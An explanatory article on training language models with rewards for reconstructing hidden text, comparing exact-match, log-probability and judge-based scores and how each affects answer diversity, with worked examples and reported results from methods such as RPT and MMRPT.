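# Reconstruction rewards when the hidden text is only one of many valid answers

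## How a hidden passage becomes a reward, and why one answer key is not enough

A reconstruction reward is a training score based on how well a language model recovers a passage removed from an existing text. The removed passage, or withheld target, serves as the answer key. Psychologists have given people the same exercise, called the cloze task, since the 1950s. Participants read an unfinished sentence and supply the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who supply it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) gives the example "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for which people's top five answers were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp.

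That spread of answers is the result of the psychologist's experiment, but it is a problem when training a model on the same exercise. The text contains only one of the words, so a score that checks for that word counts the other four as mistakes.

### From a text to a training signal

The task builder starts with almost any document, such as a web page, textbook or novel, and uses a program to remove a piece of it. The piece can be a single token (the unit in which language models read and write, usually a word or part of one), a sentence or a whole chapter. The model may see only the text before the gap or the text on both sides. It writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. A scoring rule compares what the model wrote with the removed text and returns a number.

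That number changes the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Researchers in this field call the model under training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs, so the same prompt can yield different outputs on different tries. Training relies on those differences. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), whose Reinforcement Pre-Training hides the next token of a text, sample eight outputs for each context. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then gives every output a group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group, usually divided by the group's standard deviation:

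advantage of output *i* = (reward of *i* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight outputs score 1 and six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failure roughly −0.6. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, so an output that scores 0 is penalized when another output scores 1. If all eight outputs score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

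Scoring rules fall into three broad families. An exact-match reward is 1 if the output equals the withheld target, or an allowed opening part of it, and 0 otherwise. A probability reward ignores the model's own answer and uses the probability that a model gives the withheld target after the reasoning, either for the whole target or averaged over its tokens. The logarithm of that probability, called the log-probability reward, is also used in ordinary pretraining. In the third family, a second language model judges whether the output and the target agree in content. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reward for next-segment reasoning, where the hidden piece is usually a sentence.

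### The appeal of unlabelled text

Developers want to use hidden passages as rewards mainly because they are short of training tasks. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly used questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems that end in a number or coding problems with tests. Dong and colleagues point out that such data is scarce, and that human preference ratings, another common source of reward, are costly. Raw text is plentiful, and a model's attempt to fill a gap in it can be scored without a human grader.

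Models also use up the existing checkable tasks. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes solved and sometimes failed only about a quarter of its 136,000 training tasks. On each of the others, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so it had nothing to learn from them.

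They then had GPT-5 remove important reasoning steps from texts that earlier dataset builders had usually discarded because no program could check them, including olympiad proofs and free-form textbook answers. This produced over 0.7 million new tasks, around 70% of which still taught the model something. Another 1,100 GPU hours of training raised the model's science result by 3.48 percentage points with the new tasks added, compared with 0.13 points with the old tasks alone. For cybersecurity, where they knew of no open dataset of this kind, they made about 180,000 tasks from scraped web pages.

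Lu and colleagues turned each gap into a multiple-choice question, with GPT-5 writing the wrong options. This format avoids much of the trouble with answer keys because the model can only pick from a list (though one of the supposedly wrong options might be acceptable). If a reward lets the model write freely, the model can give a good answer that the key lacks.

### One target, several good answers

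Suppose that half of all writers who began a sentence with "The bridge was closed on Monday because" would continue "inspectors found a crack", 30% would write "of high winds" and 20% "a lorry had struck the railing", and that the hidden text uses the first. The percentages are invented so that we can work out exactly what a score does. A model's answer can relate to the hidden text in four ways, which two simple scoring rules treat as follows.

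| Output | What it is | Exact match | Judge of same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| inspectors found a crack | the withheld target | 1 | 1 |
| a crack turned up during an inspection | a paraphrase | 0 | 1 |
| of high winds | a valid alternative | 0 | 0 |
| the river is forty metres wide | a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

A paraphrase restates the withheld target in other words, while a valid alternative has different content that a competent reader would still accept in that place. Scoring either one as wrong is a false negative, but the two need different remedies. A judge that compares meanings can recognize a paraphrase as correct, but not a valid alternative. If the target says a bridge was closed because of a crack and the model's answer says high winds, a judge that applies its test correctly has to return 0 because the reasons are different.

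Checkable questions have a mild form of the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* observes that *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026)

's own point of departure, the typical rule-based checker, accepts one form of an answer and gives zero to other valid ones.

Whether an ending is valid depends on the visible context, not on what actually happened. This bridge closed because of a crack, but the model saw only seven words, and high winds are consistent with all of them. If those words had followed a paragraph about the annual inspection, fewer endings would fit. If they had followed a storm warning, high winds would be the better guess and a crack would be slightly odd.

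Real prose often allows more than one plausible next word. Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, had about 40 people guess each word of 55 short passages from news, popular science and fiction, some 2,700 words in total. Only 5% of the content words were highly predictable, and for most words the readers' most common guess differed from the author's choice. A model that always gave the most common guess would therefore fail an exact-match test on most words. Readers were much better at predicting the grammar and rough meaning of the next word, which gives some support for scoring by meaning.

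These were single words, and guessing a word is not quite the same as judging it acceptable. When a sentence or a chapter is missing, there are presumably more good answers. Valid answers are also harder to separate from wrong ones, because an output may satisfy some aspects of a request and miss others. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes this about open-ended tasks.

### Rejected answers, copied style, lost variety

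The most direct harm is that training penalises valid answers. If the policy writes "of high winds" while another sample in the group names the crack, the wind answer falls below the group average and training makes it less likely, just as it would an answer about the width of the river. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, also worry about the effect on reasoning. In their example, Mary works in a hospital among patients and medical staff, and the model has to fill in her job. The text has "nurse", which the untrained model already prefers to "doctor". A reward tied to "nurse" favours a chain of thought that presents it as the only possible conclusion, so training can turn a mild preference into a confident argument.

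Style imitation means gaining reward by matching the author's wording, tone or format without improving the content. It is easiest to see in scores that count shared words. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses several such scores, including the fraction of the target's distinct tokens that appear in the output. If each word is a token, "inspectors found a nest" shares three of the target's four words, while "engineers discovered structural damage" shares none. Recovering the wording is the goal when detecting whether a model has trained on a given text, but rewarding it is a poor way to teach a model how to continue a report about a bridge.

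The policy may also lose diversity, which is the number and spread of different valid outputs it gives to the same prompt. It may end up writing "inspectors found a crack" every time. Shen and colleagues have some evidence in this direction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an exact-match reward on the next word. Annotators then compared its reasoning with that of three other versions, including the untrained one, in 150 contexts and picked which best covered the plausible next words, with ties allowed. They preferred the exact-match model in 25% of contexts and the untrained model in 48%.

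That finding concerns breadth of reasoning, which may not correspond to the variety of final answers, and their other results are mixed. On SharedRef, a test of how models handle ambiguous references, exact-match training raised the same Qwen model's score from 36 to 56. Narrowing therefore seems to be a real risk, but it doesn't happen automatically.

### Whether a large corpus supplies the missing answers

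A good reply to this is that training uses many examples. A large corpus contains many closed bridges, roads and ferry crossings, and if writers split 50, 30 and 20 over the reasons, the withheld targets will too. The answer keys would then be about right as a collection, even though each is too narrow by itself. Ordinary pretraining already works this way, with one observed next word for each context. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) holds that it works well because prediction over large amounts of human language yields accurate estimates of words' conditional probabilities.

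Jacobs and Grobol provide partial support. They compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with the answers of at least 100 people to each of 3,085 sentence openings. The best model's probabilities correlated with the human proportions at 0.49, and the fit generally improved with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest they tried. The models ranked the answers in roughly the right order but gave too little probability to the ones people actually produce. Words that three in four people gave received a probability of only about 0.25.

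Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, offer a likely reason. Most contexts occur only once, so training does not consistently show a model the range of valid next words for any one of them, and the model has to rely on similar contexts instead. They tested how well this works on Luke and Christianson's passages, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the two agree completely and 1 when they have no word in common. Two separate halves of the human answers were 0.42 apart on average. The distance from the human answers was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the far larger BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. GPT-2 did worst where people varied most, which is also where a single answer key is least adequate. All three models are old, and newer ones may well come closer to the human answers.

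Even if the targets are spread in the right proportions, the scoring rule also has to preserve that spread. Pretraining's log-probability objective favours a model whose probabilities match the proportions in the data, but an exact-match reward is highest on average for a policy that always writes the most common ending. A model trained with that reward can therefore learn to give cracks as the only reason for closing a bridge, even when the corpus contains all three reasons in the right proportions.

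## Predicting what a single-target score will teach

A builder can predict what a score will teach by averaging it over all the targets that a corpus might supply for the same context. Let q be the share of writers who give each valid ending. For the bridge sentence, these shares are 0.5 for the crack, 0.3 for high winds and 0.2 for the lorry. Let π be the share of the policy's answers that give each ending. The corpus supplies one target at random from q, and the policy picks an answer at random from π without access to the target.

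### Exact match favours the most common answer

An answer y scores 1 only if the hidden text is also y, which happens with probability q(y). The policy writes y with probability π(y), so the average is

expected exact-match reward = Σ π(y) q(y)

A policy that copies q earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38, while one that always writes about the crack earns 0.50.

The sum is linear in π. Moving one percentage point of probability from high winds to the crack adds 0.002 to the average, whether the policy names the crack half the time or nine times in ten. Shifting more probability to the crack therefore always raises the average, so the best policy puts all its probability on the most common ending. For the same reason, someone guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time should call heads every time.

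Rewarding the probability of the whole hidden text gives the same average reward, because that probability, after some reasoning, is the chance that an answer sampled at that point would match the text. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note this about a method called VeriFree in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Using the probability removes the luck of sampling an answer, so the training signal is less noisy, but the best policy still always names the crack. A judge that compares meanings with the hidden text has the same problem, because it pools all the paraphrases of the crack into one answer and the same calculation then applies to the pooled answers.

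### The logarithm favours the right proportions

Taking the logarithm of the probability changes the result:

expected log-probability reward = Σ q(y) log π(y)

This score is highest when π equals q. The score of q minus the score of any other policy π is Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The policy has to keep some probability on rarer endings such as the lorry. Each halving of the lorry's probability lowers the score by 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, with no limit on the total loss, while moving that probability to the crack adds less to the score each time.

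In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score for probability forecasts, such as weather forecasts, proper if forecasters can do no better on average than by reporting the probabilities they believe. The score is strictly proper if any other report does worse on average. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. They show that the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is not proper despite its intuitive appeal. It encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probabilities of the outcomes they already think most likely. The probability reward is this linear score applied to hidden text.

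The table gives the average scores of four policies, using natural logarithms. The last column is for a judge that accepts any ending that fits the visible words.

| Policy's shares: crack / high winds / lorry | Exact match | Log-probability | Judge of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.38 | −1.03 | 1 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.455 | −1.28 | 1 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.495 | −2.31 | 1 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | −∞ | 1 |

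The judge of validity gives every policy over the three answers the same score, so it rewards neither narrowing nor keeping the variety.

### When the corpus averages out

Both scores penalise a valid alternative on a single draw. If the hidden text names the crack, training on either score makes the model less likely to answer "high winds". One defence is that these penalties average out over a large corpus. We can check this by following the policy's logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, over many draws.

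If a policy already matches q and, for simplicity, answers without reasoning first, the log-probability reward's penalties on single draws cancel out on average. A text about the crack or the lorry pushes the logit for high winds down by 0.3 (in units of the step size), and a text about high winds pushes it up by 0.7. Weighted by how often each text occurs, the pushes sum to 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The pushes on the logits for the crack and the lorry also sum to zero.

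Exact match multiplies each of these pushes by the probability that the policy gave to the target. High winds now goes down by 0.15 for a crack text and 0.06 for a lorry text, and up by 0.21 for a high-winds text. The weighted total is −0.024 for high winds, −0.036 for the lorry and +0.06 for the crack. Training therefore moves the policy towards the crack, even though the corpus has all three reasons in the right proportions and the policy starts out matching them.

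*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of reward. It rewrites ordinary next-token training as reinforcement learning and finds that the implicit reward for a match is 1 divided by the probability the model gave the token. At the right proportions, a match on the crack would then receive 2, a match on high winds 3.33 and a match on the lorry 5. Rarer answers match less often, so all three average a reward of 1 and none is favored. Exact match gives 1 for any match, so an answer about high winds averages 0.3, below the policy's overall average of 0.38.

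The logarithm's benefit is less straightforward when a policy reasons before answering. The log-probability reward scores the answer probabilities that follow one particular chain of thought, so the best chain leaves them at 50, 30 and 20. Suppose a policy instead settles on one answer in each chain. Half its chains choose the crack, 30% high winds and 20% the lorry, and each gives 90% to its own choice and 5% to each of the others. Its answers overall come out at about 48, 30 and 22, which is close to q, yet its average reward is −1.90, against −1.03 for a policy whose every chain leaves the probabilities at 50, 30 and 20. So this reward discourages the one-sided arguments that worried Shen and colleagues in their nurse example, but it also discourages a policy from exploring one possibility at a time.

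One way to avoid this is to average the target's probability over several chains before taking the logarithm. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the JEPO method does this with four chains. With very many chains, the policy that commits to one answer would also score −1.03.

### What one group update does

GRPO scores each group against a single target. In the earlier group of eight with two matches, the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58 even if the other six outputs are all valid. The imbalance can be larger when the policy has already narrowed to mostly one answer. If the hidden text has the crack, and seven outputs name the crack while the eighth names high winds, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth, though also valid, gets −2.65.

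Conversely, when the text has high winds and only one output names it, that output gets +2.65. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to rare matches, so it might undo the bias towards the crack. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the division does reweight training according to how often the policy succeeds, so the simple linear sum is exact only when advantages are not divided this way.

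For the bridge, though, the reweighting is too weak to keep the policy from ending up writing only about the crack. With groups of eight, it can favour one target over another by a factor of at most about 1.4, but texts about the crack are 1.67 times as common as texts about high winds. The result could be different with three or more nearly equal answers.

With longer targets, a group will often contain no matching output. If each output has a 1% chance of matching, a group of eight has no match about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). The model learns nothing from those groups, however good the outputs were. Even groups of 32 would have no match about 72% of the time. When one output in a group of eight does match, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

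### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, restate a known formula for the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty:

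best π(y) ∝ starting probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

Since the target varies from text to text, we use the average reward, which for exact match is q(y). Suppose the starting model already has the right proportions and β is 0.1. The crack gets a weight of 0.5 × exp(5), high winds 0.3 × exp(3) and the lorry 0.2 × exp(2). Dividing each weight by the total gives shares of about 91%, 7% and 2%. With β at 1, the shares would be about 56%, 27% and 17%, much closer to the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

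The penalty keeps every answer the starting model could give at a probability above zero, but this offers little protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes from these nonzero probabilities that the policy cannot collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues treat 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that setting, the best policy for the bridge is about 10^87 times as likely to answer with the crack as with high winds, so nobody would ever see the second answer.

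The formula predicts a better outcome with a judge of validity. If all valid answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for each of them, so they keep the ratios they had in the starting model whatever the value of β. Three valid answers that start at 50, 30 and 20 percent stay there. A valid answer that the starting model rarely gave also remains rare compared with the others.

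*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes to the model, although without it the best policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a β of 0.001 on maths problems with short answers, and no penalty in their main experiments on long answers. Omitting the penalty matters less with a log-probability reward, which is already highest when the model produces the valid answers in the right proportions. Under exact match or a probability reward, the penalty may be the only thing that keeps the model producing the alternatives.

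In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sinha, Elango and Liu derive how fast one answer becomes more likely relative to another when a policy is trained without a penalty. The update to each answer is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so an answer that is already common gains faster. They argue that this leads to collapse even when the rewards are equal, which appears to contradict the formula above.

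The two results describe different situations, since the formula gives the best policy under a penalty, while Sinha and colleagues follow training on the reward alone. Also, equal rewards cause drift only while the policy still writes some wrong answers, because these lower the average reward, which gives valid answers a positive advantage. As the wrong answers disappear, all the advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows. The drift doesn't slow in this way under exact match, because exact match rewards valid answers unequally from the start.

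### Paying more for rarer matches

The inverse-probability calculation suggests fixing exact match by rewarding a match more when the policy rarely gives that answer. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. In their simplest experiment, a policy moved around a two-dimensional grid with several equally good areas. Ordinary GRPO settled on one area, while the corrected version found them all. The correction reduced the policy's distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

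When the hidden text is the only target, all the matching outputs in a group give the same answer, so the correction multiplies all the non-zero rewards by the same number. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has grown by the same factor, so the advantages do not change. The correction therefore works only if the builder also drops this division.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* divides by the group's average reward instead and shows that, as groups grow, this approaches training on the logarithm of the success rate. It aims to improve learning on hard problems with a checkable answer, so its evidence doesn't directly cover texts with several valid endings. Applying its formula to the bridge, with groups of eight, gives a best policy of 55, 30 and 15, which is close to q.

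Another approach rewards the model if at least one of several attempts matches the target. Matrenok and colleagues find that this objective, called pass@k, shifts effort from prompts where the model usually succeeds to prompts where it seldom does. When a single context has several possible targets, it also rewards the policy for hedging. With two attempts the policy should still mostly name the crack, but with eight it should spread its answers more evenly than the writers do, since one attempt in eight is often enough to match each reason.

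| Score | Crack | High winds | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact match with penalty, β = 0.1, starting at q | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| At least one match in two attempts | 61% | 35% | 3% |
| At least one match in eight attempts | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Exact match divided by the group's average, groups of eight | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Log-probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |

These are the shares each score would teach if training found the best policy and the policy wrote only these three endings. They assume no penalty, except in the penalty row.

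Subtraction can work as well as division. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose from a list of options and state its confidence, subtracts the probability the model gave its chosen option from the usual reward of 1 or 0. When the model's probabilities match the right proportions, an answer about the crack earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, one about high winds earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and so on, so no answer has an advantage. This training optimizes the Brier score, another strictly proper rule, which is based on squared errors. In three runs, the model's accuracy was within a percentage point of that from ordinary supervised training, and its stated confidence was somewhat more reliable each time.

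When matches are very rare, dividing by the group's success rate gives almost no extra weight to the rarer ones. With groups of eight, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the training signal by about 6.8 when the chance of matching is 1%, and by about 6.9 when it is 0.5%. Training on the logarithm of the match probability would instead double the multiplier when that probability halves. Each exact wording of a hidden sentence is rare, so the score with this correction behaves almost like plain exact match.

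A log-probability reward doesn't depend on a lucky match, because a program can calculate the probability of a long target directly. But the values can be extremely negative, so developers sometimes put a floor under them. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, proves that a floor makes the score improper. With its floor at a probability of 0.001, a forecaster does better on average by giving zero probability to an outcome rarer than that. The harm would be negligible for three common endings, but the probability of a whole sentence is usually far below 0.001, so all the valid sentences would get the same score.

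### Where the theory stops

These averages assume unlimited new targets for each context. Gneiting and Raftery similarly note that, in estimation, a strictly proper score leads to the true values as the number of observations grows. But a real corpus may contain the bridge sentence only once. If that text names high winds, the log-probability reward for that context is highest when the model gives high winds a probability of 1. Even if three texts shared the opening, the chance that they would include all three reasons is only 18%.

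Repeated passes over the same documents make this worse, because each repeat reuses the old target instead of drawing a new one. With enough passes, a policy can memorise the targets under any of these scores. The argument that log-probability preserves variety is therefore strongest for a single pass over a large corpus, and weak for many passes over a few thousand examples.

Ordinary pretraining can cope with single targets because a model uses the same parameters for every context and so learns from similar sentences, although Ilia and Aziz found that this works only moderately well for older models. Shared parameters can also spread a loss of variety from one context to another. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's outputs even on problems it had not yet solved, so success on those problems could not have caused the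 reduction.

Real training also stops well before the ideal policy, so experiments have to show whether the predicted differences are large enough to notice. In a partial test, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its perplexity on the reference answers, which is lower when the model gives those answers more probability. Perplexity was 13.9 after exact-match training and 2.2 after log-probability training, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. They attribute it to the log-probability model keeping some probability on all the plausible answers, while the exact-match model becomes very confident even when it is wrong. But each of these problems has one correct answer, so the result shows less overconfidence and can't show whether the model produces a wider range of valid outputs.

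Narrowing can even be useful when there is one correct answer. Wu and colleagues changed the hidden reward in pretraining so that some models concentrated more heavily on the observed token. After reinforcement learning on maths, the more concentrated models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters did better than the more varied ones, contrary to the usual expectation that variety helps a model explore.

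How much the model's answers narrow also depends on the text before the gap. Exact match teaches the most common answer for each context separately, so a model can still name high winds after a storm warning and a crack after a paragraph about an inspection. The model loses the most variety where the visible text leaves the ending open.

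## Choosing what to hide, and matching it word for word

A builder who scores answers word for word can avoid many false negatives by hiding passages that have few valid answers. The builder can find or create such passages by hiding less text, showing more of the surrounding text, supplying an outline of the missing part, filtering positions by how predictable they are, or giving the model a list of options.

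### One token at a time

When the hidden text is longer, a good answer has more places to differ from the author's wording. If each word of a good answer has a 60% chance of matching the text, given that the earlier words matched, a five-word answer matches in full about 8% of the time and a ten-word answer about 0.6%.

In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), Dong and colleagues reduce the hidden text to a single token. The model sees everything before a chosen position, reasons about what might follow and then marks a final prediction. Dong and colleagues call this next-token reasoning. They prompt the model to give the most probable next token, which an exact-match reward also trains it to do.

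They trained on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions. Many tokens in such text are easy to predict, so they first used a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to measure the entropy of its 16 most likely next tokens at each position. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. They dropped the low-entropy positions and trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the rest for 1,000 steps, using GRPO with 256 contexts per step and no penalty for diverging from the starting model.

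At first, most of those contexts could have taught the model very little. Before training, with the prompt Dong and colleagues used, at least one of eight attempts matched in only 8.5% of cases. From step 500 they added dynamic sampling, which skips groups whose outputs all get the same score.

The table gives the share of correct next tokens on 200 held-out OmniMATH samples, at positions above three levels of entropy.

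| | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The starting model was almost always wrong when it reasoned first, so part of the training taught it how to do the task. Ordinary prediction is a more useful baseline. The gain over it is three to four points, enough to match a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table doesn't include a model given ordinary pretraining on the same problems, so some of the gain might come from seeing more competition maths.

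RPT also helped on other tasks. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. After further reinforcement learning on 256 checkable questions, the RPT model scored 58.3, against 52.7 for the starting model with the same extra training. For this comparison, Dong and colleagues did test ordinary pretraining on the maths text, and it cut the starting model's score from 51.2 to 10.7 before the extra training. A single-target reward can therefore teach a model something useful even though it rejects good answers. But the training text was mostly maths, where the next step is often forced, whereas even a one-word gap in ordinary prose can have several good answers.

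### What prefix matching repairs

A model asked for the next token may write several, or divide the same letters into tokens differently from the text. RPT therefore compares bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. If the prediction is *l* bytes long, the rule is

reward = 1 if the prediction equals the first *l* bytes of the hidden continuation and one of the continuation's tokens ends at byte *l*; otherwise 0

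Take the bridge text that continues "inspectors found a crack", and suppose that each word, with the space before it, is one token.

| Prediction | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| inspectors | 1 | correct first token |
| inspectors found a | 1 | correct first three tokens |
| in | 0 | stops inside a token |
| engineers found a crack | 0 | paraphrase |
| of high winds | 0 | valid alternative |

Without the condition about token endings, a model that wrote "in" would earn the reward for matching the first two letters of "inspectors", even if it was going to write "in places the deck had rotted".

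The rule removes false negatives caused by answer length. It doesn't help with paraphrases and valid alternatives, which differ from the target at the first word or soon after. It also gives the model no reason to write more than one token, because each further token can lose the reward but can't increase it.

The effect of the reward at each position depends on where the possible texts diverge. Suppose three writers say that the bridge closed because "the deck had cracked", "the wind was too strong" and "the railing had broken". Predicting "the" scores 1 against all three, so that reward doesn't narrow the range of reasons the model gives or teach it anything about them. The texts diverge at the next word, where exact match favours the most common noun. A filter that drops predictable positions will tend to drop "the" and keep the noun.

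Dong and colleagues also tried two variants. One scored only the first token, and the other gave a wrong token a reward equal to the probability the model assigned to it. Both performed about as well as prefix matching. The second gives a valid alternative some credit, but only in proportion to how likely the model already was to write it.

### Showing more of what surrounds the gap

Text after the gap can rule out answers that the text before it allows. If the article on the bridge goes on to mention welders, high winds become a poor explanation. Li and colleagues use this in one of their tasks, where the model fills in a missing sentence using the text before and after it.

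Mathematical solutions suit the approach well because the lines before and after a formula often determine it. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, hide key formulas and theorem names and leave the rest of the solution visible. A program compares the mathematical content of each answer with the original, using text similarity when it can't make that comparison, and averages the scores across the gaps. This accepts some differences in notation but can still reject a valid answer when two theorems would each justify the same step.

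Their other task shows the model every step of a solution in shuffled order and asks for the original sequence. The model doesn't have to write the steps itself, so paraphrasing is no longer a problem. The score is the share of steps the model puts in their original positions. If the model swaps two steps of a six-step proof that don't depend on each other, it scores 4/6 even though the proof is still good. If it moves the first step to the end, every step is out of position and it scores 0, although the other five are still in the right order relative to each other.

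Wang and colleagues trained models on these tasks before ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 40.8% of the AMC 2023 competition problems on the first attempt, against 36.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training, the gain was smaller, from 62.3% to 63.0%. The results combine both tasks, so we can't tell whether the formulas or the reordering helped more.

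Text on both sides of a gap is not enough if the gap is poorly placed. *PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia, rewarding exact matches. Hiding random spans of several tokens, with text on both sides, worked less well and less steadily than hiding the next token at a random point. The spans were also longer than the single token, which may have cancelled the benefit of the extra context.

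Giving the model an outline of the missing passage restricts the answer more directly. VR-CLI, a method for training models to plan stories, shows the model a synopsis of the hidden chapter. In the bridge example, the note "reason: structural damage" would exclude high winds. But it would also give away the part worth working out, and the model would still have to guess whether the author wrote "a crack" or "cracking". An outline excludes other valid answers but not paraphrases of the original, which word-for-word matching handles badly, so outlines work better with a score that tolerates different wording.

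### Hiding words that need a picture

An image can resolve ambiguity in a text. *MMRPT* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that take both images and text as input. For example, a caption that begins "A bus waits outside the" could continue in many ways, but a photograph of a bus outside a library rules out most of them.

They choose the gaps in two stages. First, a vision-language model reads the image and its caption, and they measure how much of its attention (the weights with which it draws on different parts of its input) goes to the image during each sentence. A separate text-only model then marks the words in the highest-scoring sentences that a person could not work out without the image. Each training example hides one marked word or phrase at its first appearance and omits all later sentences so that they can't reveal the answer. This may also remove context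 that would have helped to determine the answer.

The paper's introduction describes a reward model that judges meaning and faithfulness to the image, but the reward the paper defines compares strings. An answer scores 1 if it matches the hidden words in full or just their opening tokens, and following the format earns a further reward. If the hidden phrase is "red double-decker", then "red" earns full credit while "double-decker" earns none, although both are true of the bus. The model can use the picture to rule out false descriptions, but not to work out which true one the caption writer chose.

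Without further fine-tuning, the gains were small. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all seven benchmarks, by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on six and slipped slightly on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. The difference was larger after Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on visual maths. Its ChartQA score fell from 84.1% to 67.7% without the earlier training, but only to 83.7% with it. They did not compare their gaps with randomly chosen caption words, so the results are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the choice of what to hide.

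### Uncertain because hard, or because open

RPT filters out predictable positions because a model learns little from a token it would have got right anyway. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) seems to support filtering out more positions. It reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning works mainly through the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and that training on the other 80% alone makes performance much worse.

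But those tokens were in the model's own reasoning, and the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could continue from an uncertain point in any way that led to the right result. When a builder hides an uncertain token in somebody else's text, the model earns the reward only by reproducing the author's choice.

Entropy can't distinguish a difficult position from one with several valid answers. The three reasons for closing the bridge, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, have an entropy of 1.03 using natural logarithms. Suppose another text gives 1,200 and 450, and the next token is their difference. A model that hasn't done the subtraction might assign 50% to 750, 30% to 850 and 20% to 650. The entropy is again 1.03, so an entropy filter would treat the two positions alike. Reasoning can settle the subtraction, but it can only produce an argument for one of several good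 reasons for closing the bridge.

Xing and colleagues found that the choice of corpus matters a great deal. When they kept the 20% of Wikipedia tokens with the highest entropy, to approximate RPT, training collapsed. The outputs in each group became all right or all wrong, which left the model nothing to learn from. Training did not collapse when they chose positions at random. Their explanation is that uncertain tokens in OmniMATH are usually hard but learnable, while many in Wikipedia are noisy and unpredictable. Valid alternatives are probably part of the reason (a biography can turn next to a person's schooling or to their parents), though the experiment doesn't separate them from errors in the text.

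One response is to introduce the uncertain positions gradually. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, criticise RPT for sampling difficult tokens indiscriminately. They start with low-entropy positions and move towards high-entropy ones. They report up to 64.91% better language-modelling performance than earlier methods, with about a fifth of the reasoning length. Their method also limits how long the model reasons and adds ordinary next-token training, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the ordering alone.

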